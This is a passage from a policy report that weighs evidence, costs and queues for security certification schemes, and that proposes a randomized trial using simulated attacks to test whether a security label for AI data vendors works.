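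A case from the NCSC resembles the proposed AI label more closely. One of Britain's largest wealth management companies asked its network of more than 2,800 independent firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Selection bias is less of a concern because the company asked the whole network. But if the company acted after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. It may also have introduced other measures at the same time.

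Most buyers can't tell whether requiring the certificate has helped. In DSIT's survey, 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to judge. AI developers would have the same difficulty, because a vendor may never discover that somebody copied its instructions.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and TISAX

DSIT's survey also included 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they had only some of the five basic technical defences in place. The group is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is plausible because the ISO certificate covers a management system rather than particular defences. An AI label should therefore require tests of specific defences even if the supplier already holds an ISO certificate.

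Better business results after certification wouldn't show that a company's security had improved, because it can win more work just by having the right certificate. In the same survey, 69% of Cyber Essentials holders believed the scheme had made them more competitive, and a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate.

Magić reports that TISAX assessments have led to "well over 100,000" security improvements, or about five for each of the 21,000 locations assessed. The figure comes from ENX itself and counts fixes, not prevented break-ins. It does suggest that the audits have an effect, because an assessor found something at a typical location and the supplier fixed it. The fixes may range from closing a serious gap to updating a document, and suppliers would have made some of them without an audit.

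To show that TISAX prevents theft, a study would have to compare similar suppliers with and without a label, using a measure of security that doesn't come from the audit. ENX could help by releasing anonymous data on the kinds of gaps its assessors find and how often the same gaps reappear three years later. Recurring gaps would suggest that suppliers improve their security for the audit and then let it lapse.

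### What certification costs

When the US defence department issued the CMMC rule in 2024, it estimated what companies would pay to be assessed. Its Level 2 estimates cover three years and include the yearly affirmations.

| Assessment | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment, each year | About $6,000 | About $4,000 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
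| Level 2, outside audit | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

These estimates leave out the cost of the security measures, because earlier contract terms already required them. That helps explain why the five-person company at the November 2026 hearing received a quote almost twice the estimate for a small company. A data vendor starting from ordinary office security would probably pay well over the audit fee in total.

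The payment-card scans and website seals were much cheaper. A scan cost between $236 and $2,995 a year, and TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 for its seal. These fees covered automatic checks or a review of the applicant's own answers, so they are a poor guide to the price of an audit in which a specialist tries to copy a dummy weights file.

Cheaper schemes lose participants over cost too. The UK government's process evaluation found that cost was a key reason organisations let their Cyber Essentials certificates lapse. It suggested considering lower fees for start-ups and renewals, or a three-year certificate with yearly audits, but noted that a longer certificate would make it harder to ensure that holders met the latest requirements.

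### Waiting for an assessment

A supplier can also lose business while it waits for an assessment. FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with the number of cloud companies seeking authorization, and Mitch and colleagues report that some federal agencies responded by using services that didn't have it. A slow scheme can therefore push buyers towards suppliers it hasn't assessed. BBBOnLine also had a backlog for its stricter website seal. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman studied the seal, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

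Queues are likely to be worst at the start. The hypothetical scheme for 200 AI suppliers needed only 16 full-time auditors because it spread the audits evenly over three years. If developers instead required all 200 suppliers to hold a label within six months, the 36-day audits would take 7,200 days of work. If each auditor could work 75 days in those six months, the scheme would need 96 auditors, most of whom would have little to do afterwards. Spreading the first deadlines over three years, starting with the suppliers that hold the most sensitive material, would avoid this.

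Enforcement also requires staff after the first audits. The US office that enforces security rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, according to Mitch and colleagues, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. An AI scheme staffed only for initial audits could have no one to investigate a reported break-in.

### Small suppliers

Certification costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. The defence department estimates that a Level 2 audit costs a small company about $35,000 a year and a larger one about $39,000. That is 3.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 million and 0.04% for one with sales of $100 million. Mitch and colleagues likewise warn that overly strict security standards for AI developers could favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market.

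Supporters of certification reply that small suppliers already bear a similar burden from security questionnaires. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* describes large organisations overwhelming small suppliers with long and varied questionnaires, which a single certificate could partly replace. In DSIT's survey, 76% of holders said their certificate reduced customers' checks on them. As buyers, 48% said they saved time checking suppliers that had the standard certificate, and 59% said the same of suppliers with Cyber Essentials Plus.

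Both arguments can be correct for different suppliers. If a vendor has *k* buyers, answering each buyer's own checks costs *q* a year, and a label costs *A* a year but leaves *r* of extra questions from each buyer, then the label saves money when:

*k* × (*q* − *r*) > *A*

If *q* is $10,000, *r* is $2,000 and *A* is $35,000 (all invented figures), a vendor needs at least five buyers for certification to save it money. Mercor, which expects audits from five large AI companies, could save money. A small specialist that works for one developer would pay $35,000 to avoid $8,000 of paperwork.

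The saving also depends on buyers dropping their own questionnaires. DSIT concluded that Cyber Essentials simplifies these checks for some organisations and supply chains but not all. Developers that adopt a shared label should therefore agree in the contract which questions they will no longer ask, so that vendors don't pay for the label and still have to fill in the forms.

Small companies can take part in a cheap, basic scheme such as Cyber Essentials. Companies with fewer than 50 staff hold 69% of its standard certificates, though they also make up the vast majority of British businesses. Only 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff are certified, compared with 31% of those with 250 or more. This gap doesn't show that the smallest businesses were unable to take part, because many of them have probably never needed a certificate. A scheme that required SL3 would cost far more, and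 fewer small companies would probably take part unless they could work in a larger company's secured workspace.

### A trial among data vendors

Developers could test whether a label works by randomizing when vendors must have it. Suppose several developers agree to require the label from all their data vendors within two years. They could draw lots to decide which half must have it after one year and which after two. Some vendors would have to wait in any phased introduction, so drawing lots would add little cost. Because the groups are chosen by chance, they should have similar security at the start, and the label would probably be the cause of any clear difference after a year.

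Counting breaches wouldn't work with so few companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many vendors in each:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of vendors without the label that suffer the event, and *p*₂ is the share of vendors with it that do. If the label cut the yearly chance of a known breach from 5% to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 vendors in each group. Certified vendors may also notice more breaches, which would distort the comparison.

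A trial that used simulated attacks would need far fewer vendors. If testers could steal a dummy set of instructions from 60% of vendors without a label and 30% of those with one, 40 vendors in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. With 20 in each, the trial could reliably detect only a larger fall, such as from 60% to 20%. The testers shouldn't know which vendors have the label, and they should try some attacks that its requirements don't mention, so that a vendor can't do well just by preparing for the audit.

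The trial would have to measure at least five things:

- **Security before anyone applies.** Testers would attack every vendor at the start, and each vendor would say whether it would have sought the label voluntarily. Comparing the volunteers with the rest would measure selection.
- **Theft and tampering after a year.** Testers would record how many dummy files they stole, how many altered examples they slipped into a dataset, and how long each vendor took to notice.
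- **Vendors that fail or leave.** The analysis should keep them in the group to which the draw assigned them. If the weakest vendors dropped out and nobody counted them, the label would look more effective than it was.
- **Costs.** Vendors would record audit fees, staff time, new equipment, delayed contracts and the hours they saved on questionnaires. Developers would record any expertise they lost when a small vendor left.
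- **Security later in the label's life.** The testers would return after 18 months or more to see whether the improvement had lasted. By then the second group would have labels too, so this would show only how the first group had changed.

Some vendors in the second group would probably start improving before their deadline, which would make the label look less effective than it is. The testers could partly correct for this by asking when each vendor made its changes and why. The developers would also have to treat the two groups alike apart from the label, because if they sent their most sensitive projects only to labelled vendors, those vendors might become more careful because of the projects rather than the label.

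The same trial could test whether vendors or the scheme should choose assessors. Half the vendors in the first group could pick their own, and the scheme could assign assessors to the other half at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. If vendors that chose their own assessor passed more often but lost more dummy files, the developers would have direct evidence that the scheme should choose. With only 20 vendors in each half, the trial would miss a modest difference, so a null result wouldn't prove that it doesn't matter who chooses.

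The UK government's process evaluation recommended budgeting at least £120,000 for a study based mainly on surveys. A trial with simulated attacks would cost more. If each test took a specialist ten days at $2,000 a day, testing 80 vendors three times would cost $4.8 million. That is less than a tenth of one of the $50 million data contracts that Mercor describes, and several developers could share the cost.
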